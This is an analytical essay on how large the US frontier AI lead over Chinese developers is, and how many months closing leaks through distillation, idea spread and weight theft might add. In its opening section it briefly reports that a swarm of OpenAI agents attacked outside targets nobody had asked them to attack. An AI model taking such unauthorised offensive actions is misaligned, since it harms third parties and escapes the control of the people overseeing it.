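# How many months of frontier AI lead security and secrecy could preserve

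## What a lead in months means and how it leaks away

A few companies, at present chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable AI models. These models and their makers are the frontier, and any developer whose best model is less capable is a follower. AI improves quickly and regularly enough that analysts often measure the gap between the two in time. If a follower's best model today is about as good as the frontier's best model was seven months ago, the follower has a seven-month lag and the frontier has a seven-month lead.

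Followers do not catch up entirely on their own. Some train on text from the leaders' models, many use the leaders' research ideas, and a spy could steal a finished model. The question is how many months further ahead a leader would be if it stopped all of this leakage.

The size of the lead matters because it limits how much American companies can slow down without being overtaken. In September 2026 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously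 wrong. But "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have," he wrote, meaning their lead over authoritarian regimes, above all the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies slow by more than that lead, projects tied to the party that have not slowed will pull ahead. Amodei concluded that democracies should keep the lead as large as possible to give themselves "breathing room".

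In November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and again wanted the United States to keep its controls on chip exports. Anthropic makes the policy case in its scenarios for 2028, in which tighter chip controls and disruption of copying help democracies gain a commanding lead. The company is not neutral, since the copying it wants to stop also helps competitors offer cheaper alternatives to its products.

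Amodei's year or two is longer than the current lead. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow American developers. If the second figure is about right, closing the leaks would make the lower end of Amodei's range possible, which is why people who care about safety have become interested in security.

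Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that a few more months would settle much, because he thinks getting the risk very low takes many years of slowdown. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the American lead over China is far shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary whether or not leaks are stopped. Months are still the natural unit for a lead, as his group's modelling shows. Its median estimate is that a rule making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A leader seven months ahead could absorb that delay.

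Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead is far enough and got no clear answer; the policies themselves seemed to imply that more is always better. Bauschard (2026) complains in *The Race to What?* that talk of leading in AI doesn't specify which capabilities the lead is in, by how much or for how long. Both complaints are fair, and measuring the lead in months only partly addresses them. We can use months to describe how much lead a given measure would add, but whether that is enough depends on what the leader means to do with the time.

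### What goes into a model, and what gets out

Making a model takes data, methods, people and very large numbers of chips running for weeks or months. For pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, developers gather much of the public internet, and according to Qian, Chinese and American companies draw on largely the same pool. For post-training, which teaches the model to answer questions and carry out tasks, they need worked examples, expert judgements, and practice tasks with automatic scoring, known as reinforcement-learning environments. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic would rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026. This specialised material, which a newcomer cannot simply collect from the web, therefore matters more than it did.

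Methods are the know-how for combining the rest. An algorithmic insight is a technique that gets more capability from the same computing power. People find these insights through experiments, most of which fail, so headcount and the supply of chips to experiment on both matter. By Qian's figures, DeepSeek, probably the best-known Chinese developer, had about one-twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

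Analysts often fold chips and methods into one quantity, effective compute: computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. This lets them turn an advantage of any size into time. If the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, an advantage of factor *f* is worth

12 × ln(*f*) / ln(*g*) months.

If the frontier grows tenfold a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, a technique that doubles efficiency is worth 12 × ln 2 / ln 10, or about 3.6 months of lead. A follower with the leader's methods and a quarter of its chips trails by about 7.2 months. At twentyfold growth, the same technique would add only about 2.8 months, so a given secret is worth fewer months when the frontier moves faster.

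Followers get chips by buying, renting or smuggling them, and governments try to stop this with export controls. The leader's own work reaches followers through three other channels.

A lead can leak through a model's outputs when a follower sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and it is unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms. The most useful answers include the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before it replies. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic traced about 13 million distillation exchanges to the Chinese company MiniMax, which mainly wanted to improve its own model's programming.

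A lead shrinks when ideas spread. A researcher at a trailing lab reads a blog post about a promising technique, or hears at a party in San Francisco which approach a rival has dropped. The lab still has to build the system, but it skips the failed experiments.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored as a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without training it, so if an intruder copies the file from a leader's servers, the lag for that model falls to almost nothing that day.

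Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China or another state can capture most of it overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying algorithmic secrets. Parrack sees AI computing power as the dependable American advantage, since the US has about nine times as much as China. Parrack accepts that the research lead is only a few months, and wants to use part of it to make the laboratories harder to steal from.

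ChinaTalk calls the advantage of following "drafting", after the cycling term for riding close behind someone to keep up with less effort. The term covers more than leaks. In the essay's example, one of two identical laboratories waits a few months, buys the same practice tasks and datasets for a tenth of the price, and gets the same training result. Better security at the leading laboratory would not prevent this, because the seller is a third company. An estimate of everything China gains by following is therefore an upper limit on what the leader could win back through security and secrecy. Some published figures are closer to that total than to the part the leader could win back.

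### Looking back and looking forward

There are two ways to measure a lag, and they can give quite different answers. The blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes them in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward lag is the time since the frontier first had a model as good as the follower's best one today. The forward lag is the time the follower needs to reach today's frontier. Most published figures are backward lags because both dates are in the past, whereas a forward lag is a forecast.

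Suppose the leader's best model scores 160 on some test of general ability, the follower's scores 150, and the leader gains 15 points a year. The leader passed 150 eight months ago, so the backward lag is eight months however fast the follower is moving. The forward lag depends entirely on the follower's speed:

| Follower's gain (points a year) | Backward lag today | Forward lag today | Backward lag a year from now |
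|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 15 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 20 | 8 months | 6 months | 4 months |

The backward lag and the forward lag both measure the delay between the leader reaching some level and the follower reaching it. The backward lag is the delay for the follower's current level, and the forward lag is the delay for the leader's current level. The two lags are equal only when the leader and follower grow at the same rate.

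The forward lag is the one that matters for Amodei's argument. A leader that stopped at 160 would keep its lead for twelve months against the slow follower and six against the fast one, though the backward measurement gives eight months in both cases. Against a follower that gains 15 points a year, a leader that halved its pace would stay ahead for sixteen months and end up eight months behind where it would otherwise have been. The ceiling applies to the total delay, whether the leader stops or slows down.

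Real growth rates differ. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, and on scaling01's trend lines of July 2026, OpenAI gains 14.3 points a year on it, while two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, gain 13.8 and 16.2. Anthropic gains 25 points a year, or 18.1 without Claude Mythos Preview, a model it launched in April 2026 as part of a special project. With trends like these, the backward and forward lags differ too. The best Chinese models are about six months behind measured backward, but measured forward, they are projected to reach the level of Mythos Preview eleven months after its launch. The forward figure is much less certain because it extends a trend into 2027 and because scaling01 had to convert the Mythos score from Anthropic's own version of the index.

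### A quantity nobody can observe

All of these lags, backward and forward, describe followers that benefited from the leaks. ChinaTalk puts the gap without leaks at seven months plus X, where X is the time Chinese developers save by drawing on American advances. This total is the structural lag, the lag a follower would have if nothing reached it from the leaders. Analysts have to infer it because no Chinese developer has built a frontier-class model in isolation from American work.

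One way to estimate how much of a lead is lost to copying is to work out how long a lead the leaders' extra chips ought to give them, compare that with their actual lead, and attribute the shortfall to copying. But the shortfall also includes the effect of anything else that helps the follower, such as better engineering. ChinaTalk thinks this objection is weak, since a company short of chips can run fewer experiments and so has no obvious way to out-invent one with plenty. Chinese developers have made celebrated gains in efficiency, but American companies adopted those too. The other method is to test a single channel directly, for instance by training a model with and without copied outputs and comparing the two. This gives cleaner evidence, but only about what a certain amount of copied data did for one model, and it is hard to infer from that how much copying shortens a whole country's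 lag.

Even a perfect estimate of X would need a date, because the lag grows gradually after the leaks stop. The follower keeps what it has already copied but progresses more slowly. Suppose the follower in the table gains 15 points a year with help and would gain 10 without it. If the leader stops every leak, the lag is still eight months that day and twelve months a year later. The lag eventually levels off at its structural value if the follower's own chips and methods improve as fast as the leader's, and keeps growing if they improve more slowly.

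The losses through each channel can't be estimated separately and added up. A follower with stolen weights has less need to distil the same model, and a follower that loses access to outputs may put more effort into recruiting or hacking. Where one channel can replace another, most of the benefit to the leader comes from closing the last one.

The leaks also complicate Amodei's ceiling, which treats the follower's speed as independent of the leader's. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. ChinaTalk gives a similar example for delayed releases. If American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, and drafting behind them is worth six months to Chinese developers, those developers lose roughly six months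 of new material to learn from and the gap may hardly change.

Closing the channels lengthens the lead, but it also means the follower no longer slows when the leader does, which is a problem for anyone who wants to close them in order to slow down. A leader with every channel closed would be close to Amodei's limit, in which each month of delay uses up a month of lead. With the channels open, the lead is shorter but runs out more gradually. How the two effects balance depends on X, which is how much of the follower's speed comes from the leader's progress.

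### Whose lag

Nearly all the estimates compare leading American companies with Chinese ones, most often Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM). MiniMax and Xiaomi appear mainly in accusations of distillation. "China's lag" means the lag of whichever of these companies has the best model that month, and the others are further behind. The phrase also hides differences in how much each company copies. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the roughly 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Chinese companies in the February disclosure that ChinaTalk cites.

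American companies can be followers too. In July 2026, scaling01 found that Google's trend on the Artificial Analysis Index, a ranking weighted towards programming and office-style tasks, had already fallen behind those of the Chinese companies. An estimate of what Moonshot would lose if the leaks stopped rests largely on Moonshot's shortage of chips, so it does not apply to Google, which has plenty of chips and hires from the same pool of researchers as the leaders.

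## How large the gap is today

Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, as Qian notes, and most published estimates of the gap fall between four and eight months. Estimates vary partly because analysts use different tests and partly because they convert scores into dates differently. Depending on the conversion, the same model on the same day can be estimated as two or eight months behind.

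### Turning scores into months

The best-documented method of measuring the gap comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Its Capabilities Index combines results from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126 on the index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

To compare countries, Epoch keeps only the models that set a national record at release. For each day, it then calculates the backward lag, which is the time since the last day on which the best American model was no better than the best Chinese one. It treats scores within one point as equal.

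No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, so until then the measured gap between the best American and Chinese models was the time since GPT-4's release. It grew by one day every day until it reached 14 months, the longest in the data, then shrank at once when a better Chinese model arrived. Measured gaps always lengthen until the follower releases a better model and then drop, so an average over many months is more informative than the figure for any one day. Epoch's average from 2023 to late 2025 is seven months, and the gap never fell below four.

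Epoch AI later compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed, so this is also roughly a US–China comparison. But Epoch's earlier estimates of the two gaps differed. It put the open-weight lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and the average US–China lag at seven months for almost the same years. Open models from American companies such as Meta may account for part of the difference. The rest probably comes from a change in what counts as catching up.

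### What counts as catching up

Every score on the index is uncertain, because a different choice of benchmarks would have given a slightly different number. To account for this in the open-weight comparison, Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates all the scores each time. If an open model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these reruns, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up. This rule favors the open model, since one that is probably a little worse still counts as a match. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average gap rose from four months to six.

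Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open-weight model in Epoch's spring data, makes a good test case. It came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, which put it above GPT-5 (150.0) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Its lag on the day of release depends on which step of the American staircase one counts from:

| Rule applied to Kimi K2.6 | Counting from | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
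|---|---|---|
| Release of a model it had already beaten (GPT-5) | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| Straight line between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 24 September 2025 | 6.8 months |
| Release of the first model that beat it (Gemini 3 Pro) | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Benefit of the doubt, if that allows a tie with GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) | 5 February 2026 | 2.4 months |

The last row counts from February because no closed model overtook GPT-5.2 Pro until then. All four answers come from the same scores and none is a mistake, so an analyst could easily support either a small gap or a large one.

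Epoch also measured the vertical distance between the two frontiers, which provides a check on these figures that doesn't require matching models. The distance averaged 8 points over the same five months, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. OpenAI gains 14.3 points a year on the trend lines in the previous section, so 8 points take 6.7 months, with a range of roughly six to nine. This agrees with the stricter rule, so six to seven months is a better reading of Epoch's spring data than the four months in its headline.

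Small revisions to the scores can also change the measured gap by months. In Epoch's data from late 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, and no Chinese model had yet matched OpenAI's o3, released that April, which scored 146.8. By the following May, Epoch had revised V3.2 to 146.5 and o3 to 147.3. Under the one-point rule, V3.2 now ties with o3 and xAI's Grok 4 (147.4), and the first American model clearly ahead of it is GPT-5. When V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025, China was about seven and a half months behind by the old scores and under four by the new ones. V3.2's score rose by less than two points, well within the uncertainty Epoch attaches to it.

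### What government testers found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, some of them unpublished. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

The method comes from exam marking. When students sit different papers, statisticians can estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

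p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI fitted this model to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then reported ability on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, those scores imply that Opus 4.6 succeeds about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

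CAISI found V4 most similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. It counted from the release of the model that V4 matched, the convention that gave Kimi the longest lag in the table above, so some of the difference between its figure and Epoch's comes from the counting method. But CAISI also found a gap of roughly eight months between trend lines drawn through each country's frontier models, a method that doesn't depend on a match with any one model.

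DeepSeek claimed a shorter lag, writing in its technical paper that V4 trails the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months" (quoted in Chris McGuire, *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). The paper compares V4's reasoning and ability to carry out tasks with those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, which came out four to five months before V4. McGuire thinks the company's range is broadly consistent with the usual estimate of seven months, but suspects the real gap may be growing because American companies now use AI to speed up their development.

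By July the best Chinese model on CAISI's tests was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lag about six months. In cybersecurity the closest match was Opus 4.6, from February, so the lag there was about four months. Taken literally, these estimates imply that the best Chinese models advanced from GPT-5's level to GPT-5.2's, four months of American progress, in under eight weeks. A sudden jump of that size is possible, but errors of a month or two in each estimate could also explain it.

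In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only cybersecurity, put the lag of the leading open-weight models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. Most of the width of the range comes from the difference between the two kinds of test used.

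Each narrow task tests a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The testers also ran models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into step by step without help. One range requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On it, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cybersecurity even when it was new.

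The gap looked wider on long tasks than on short ones. UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because there are fewer ranges than tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. It also notes that it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underrates them slightly.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, is close to the frontier on one measure and well behind on another. It tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking on Arena, a site where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). By that measure the lag was close to zero. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported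 a joint British and American government test of its hacking ability. In the corporate network test, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also asked K3 to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average.

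The joint assessment gives no figure in months, and one would be hard to derive. K3 beat GLM-5.2, which had matched a model from February, but fell well short of the summer's best models. Its lag in cybersecurity was therefore less than about five months, though the K3 estimate rests on a single benchmark. The tie on Arena was also real, but people choosing between two chat answers reward qualities like clarity and tone, which a follower can apparently match sooner than the ability to break into a network.

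### Do public benchmarks flatter followers?

Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on similar problems or by accidentally including the answers in its training data. Epoch lists this as a reason its estimate of the open-weight gap may be too low. It notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers push harder to raise public scores. Training on a rival's outputs may have a similar effect.

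CAISI's results suggest that the gap can be four to six months larger in an independent evaluation than in a developer's own account of its model. CAISI judged that the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's own tests, which it had committed to before seeing any results, put V4 eight months behind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7, from April, and its successor Opus 4.8, which would put it at most two months behind. CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private coding test.

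This difference overstates the bias in an index like Epoch's, because developers choose which results to publish and favor good ones, whereas Epoch uses whatever benchmarks it can get. Comparing public and private tests of similar skills is more useful, and CAISI has made such a comparison. SWE-Bench Verified is a public set of real software bugs. PortBench, a private test built by CAISI, requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language.

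| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek V4 is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 34 points behind on PortBench, which is private. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model that nobody accuses of copying, has almost the same pair of scores as V4, so the wider gap on the private test isn't strong evidence that V4's public scores are inflated. PortBench may just be harder, so that it separates models that SWE-Bench Verified no longer can. The three mathematics tests separate models even less well, since V4 and GPT-5.5 both score at least 96% on all of them. V4 also scored 32% against GPT-5.5's 71% on a public set of hacking challenges, so keeping test questions private can't be the only reason for the large gaps.

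I estimate the effect on an independent index at two months or less, roughly the difference between Epoch's stricter figure of six months and CAISI's eight. That comparison is loose because the two figures differ in their choice of models and counting methods as well as in their tests.

Tests that are too easy cause a similar problem when analysts report a gap in percent. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, October 2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed by only 3% on a benchmark called LiveBench, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's new V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. That 2.3-point gap could be two weeks of progress or a year, depending on how fast scores rise near the top of the test. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

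### The newest figures

The latest estimate comes second-hand from Tom's Hardware. Its late November 2026 article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Epoch had put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article also cites Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models, and suggests that the gap could now be widening to as much as nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index that autumn, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. That is a large gap, but Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, so finding when an American model first scored 47 would require rescoring the older models.

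| Date | Follower | Measure | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese model each day | Capabilities Index | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model each day | Capabilities Index | 4 on average, or 6 under the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek's own assessment | 3 to 6 | Council on Foreign Relations |
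| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains, some private tests | About 8 | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four domains, some private tests | About 6 | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity only | About 4 | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity only | 4 to 7 | UK AISI |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models | Mozilla's estimate | 3 to 6 | Tom's Hardware |
| November 2026 | GLM 5.3 | Epoch's estimate | 6 to 7 | Tom's Hardware |

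The low figures in the table come mostly from lenient matching rules, developers' own claims, or tests that cover only cybersecurity. Broad tests with a stricter matching rule show a gap of six to eight months, and I would use about seven for the best Chinese model overall.

### Models that nobody outside has used

Every figure in the table compares models that people outside the company could test, but leading developers also have unreleased models. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were each used internally for months before release, and that companies have a growing incentive to keep their best systems private as those systems become useful for research. It gives the example of an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the company did not plan to release for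 months. Epoch also says its estimate of the gap may be too small because of unreleased models, but doesn't say by how much.

Followers test their models before release as well, so the correction is the difference between the two delays:

true lag = released lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

The backward lag includes the leader's delay in releasing the older model that the follower has just matched. If DeepSeek V4 is about as good as GPT-5, that delay is how long OpenAI had GPT-5 before releasing it in August 2025, and whatever OpenAI is hiding today doesn't affect the lag.

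Epoch's own table lists OpenAI's o3 as announced on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, nearly four months later. Dating o3 from its announcement would add those four months to the lag of any follower that matched it, less the follower's own delay before release. This is a single case, the wait may have been unusually long, and the version OpenAI showed in December may have differed from the one it released in April. But OpenAI must have had the model for some time before announcing it. A correction of one to four months seems reasonable, which would lengthen a gap of seven months between released models to between eight and eleven.

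Unreleased models affect the forward lag more directly. In the previous section's example, a follower at 150 that gained 15 points a year needed eight months to reach the leader's 160. If the leader also had an unreleased model at 165, the follower would need twelve months to match it. A leader that paused would therefore have more time than the public scores indicate, as long as nobody stole the unreleased model.

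## Estimates of the gap with and without copying

The seven-month lag reflects what Chinese companies can learn from American ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated how far behind they would be without copying by comparing computing power. According to ChinaTalk, which calls this the best work on the question so far, IFP found that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, even after counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, to roughly its actual length.

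80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, gives the same estimate that distillation closes roughly half the gap, and says this is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

IFP judged the size of the effect from experiments such as DeepSeek's training of smaller models on the output of its own large reasoning model, R1. ChinaTalk describes this evidence as useful but scarce, and says other people's estimates fall in a similar range, with fairly high variance.

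ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months starts from the observed lag of six to seven months and adds slightly more than IFP's 6.5 months, because drafting includes more than distillation. It is therefore not independent of IFP's estimate.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to an October article in the Hindustan Times. This matches IFP's proportion, and the article gives no separate calculation, so Khan's estimate may be the same finding. But the article starts from a gap of three to six months, so doubling it gives six to twelve months rather than thirteen. Tom's Hardware thinks the gap could reach nine months if American companies succeed in curbing distillation, but its article also covers new limits on renting chips, so it is hard to attribute the increase to distillation alone.

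### From a chip advantage to months

The first section's formula for turning an advantage into months follows from comparing a follower with the frontier's own past. Let *E* be the frontier's effective compute today, and suppose it grows by a factor *g* each year. Then *t* months ago the frontier had

*E* × *g*^(−*t*/12).

A follower with equally good methods and 1/*f* as many chips has *E*/*f* today. Its lag is the value of *t* that makes the two quantities equal:

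*g*^(*t*/12) = *f*, so *t* = 12 × ln(*f*) / ln(*g*).

This assumes that effective compute determines how capable a model is, and that the frontier has been growing at a steady rate.

With IFP's figures, *f* is 16 and *t* is 13, which makes *g* about 13. That is close to a common rule of thumb of fifteenfold growth a year, in which the computing power used for training grows fivefold and methods become three times as efficient. The table's values are calculated from the formula, not taken from IFP, which may have made the conversion differently.

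| Yearly growth of the frontier's effective compute | Months a 16-fold advantage is worth | Months a 4-fold advantage is worth | Months left to explain if the actual lag is 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 20.7 | 10.3 | 14.2 |
| 13-fold (implied by IFP's figures) | 13.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 15-fold | 12.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 30-fold | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |

A fourfold advantage is worth half as many months as a sixteenfold one at any growth rate, because four is the square root of sixteen. "Half the gap" and "four times the chips" are therefore the same claim in different units. The number of months is much less certain, because it depends on a growth rate that nobody can measure directly.

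IFP's figures fit the measured lags. If copying turns a sixteenfold disadvantage into a fourfold one, the follower should be eight months behind when the frontier grows eightfold a year and six months behind when it grows sixteenfold. The rule of thumb of fifteenfold growth falls between those two rates, and broad tests of Chinese models show lags of six to eight months. But anything else that made Chinese companies' chips four times as effective would fit those lags equally well.

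### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The two accounts differ on what the 16 measures. ChinaTalk says it is the ratio between the top American and Chinese laboratories, while 80,000 Hours says that the United States as a whole has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's version is more detailed and suits the calculation better, because individual laboratories train models. IFP probably used this version, though a national ratio could differ a lot from a ratio between companies.

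Published ratios vary. The AI Futures Project has assumed a fivefold American advantage but expected China to be only three to six months behind, partly because each country's chips are spread over many companies and uses. Parrack puts the national ratio at about nine. Epoch AI's Anson Ho uses ten as a round figure for the ratio between frontier companies and poorer ones. The next table keeps the growth rate at thirteenfold and changes only the ratio.

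| Leader's advantage in computing power | Who uses it | Lag from chips alone | Left to explain if the actual lag is 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | AI Futures Project | 7.5 months | 1.0 month |
| 9-fold | Parrack | 10.3 months | 3.8 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10.8 months | 4.3 months |
| 16-fold | IFP | 13.0 months | 6.5 months |

With a fivefold ratio, chips explain nearly the whole gap, leaving almost no effect to attribute to copying. The ratios in the table have different dates and count different things, so they are not equally good estimates. But the table shows that someone who mistook a national ratio for a ratio between laboratories could get the value of copying wrong by a factor of several.

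Even an accurate ratio of total computing power may overstate the American advantage in research, because companies also need chips to serve customers and American companies have far more customers. By 80,000 Hours' figures, ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users. If, for illustration, an American laboratory used half its computing power to serve customers and a Chinese one used a quarter, a sixteenfold advantage overall would be about elevenfold in research and training. That would correspond to a lead of 11 months, leaving 4.6 months for copying to explain.

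The estimated effect of copying depends as much on the observed lag as on the ratio. *China is having another AI moment* (Hindustan Times, June 2026) cites an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. If chips alone would put Chinese companies 13 months behind, copying shortens the lag by seven to nine months on the public tests and three to five on the private ones.

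Unreleased models have a similar effect. ChinaTalk thinks that American companies add about two months to their true lead by holding models back, but leaves those months out of its 13 to 14. Adding them to the observed lag, along with the gain from drafting, gives a structural lag of 15 to 16 months. Subtracting the longer observed lag from IFP's 13 months instead reduces the value of copying to between four and five months. Subtracting fits IFP's reasoning better, since chips determine when a company can build a model, not when it releases it. A careful user of the method would therefore credit copying with fewer than 6.5 months.

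### What else could explain the difference

80,000 Hours subtracts the actual lag of 6.5 months from the 13 months predicted from chips and attributes the difference to distillation. But talent, leaked ideas and careful engineering also contribute to that difference. ChinaTalk says that IFP instead estimated the effect from distillation experiments, which is better evidence. It is still puzzling that, if distillation accounts for the whole difference, all the other advantages must add up to nothing or be cancelled by disadvantages.

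Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Ho, 2026) is a good guide to these other advantages. Ho asks whether a company with a tenth of its rivals' computing power could keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or using the leaders' models. He looks for things that help the poorer company more than the richer one, because the gap stays tenfold if both adopt the same improvement.

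Ho does not expect poorer companies to invent faster. He admires DeepSeek's inventions, which include MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs, and GRPO, a method for training models to reason. A company short of chips also has good reason to try risky techniques that would save a lot of them. But AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, which favours the leaders. The leaders probably have the best researchers too. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

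If Ho is right, the 13-month figure is too low, because the formula assumes that the follower's methods are as good as the leader's. Suppose the leader's methods were 1.5 times as efficient, as they might be if no ideas leaked. Its total advantage would then be 24-fold, and at thirteenfold growth the structural lag would be about 15 months, two months longer than the estimate based on chips alone.

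Leaked ideas affect the estimate in two ways. The 13 months already include the effect of ideas that bring a follower's methods up to the leader's standard, because the formula assumes equal methods. Ideas that let a follower skip failed experiments free up its chips for training, which shortens the actual lag and so looks like distillation. Subtracting the actual lag from the 13 months therefore misses the first effect and wrongly attributes the second to distillation.

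Ho gives some evidence that ideas spread quickly. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, several companies built their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for o1, though Epoch's figure for o1 is speculative.

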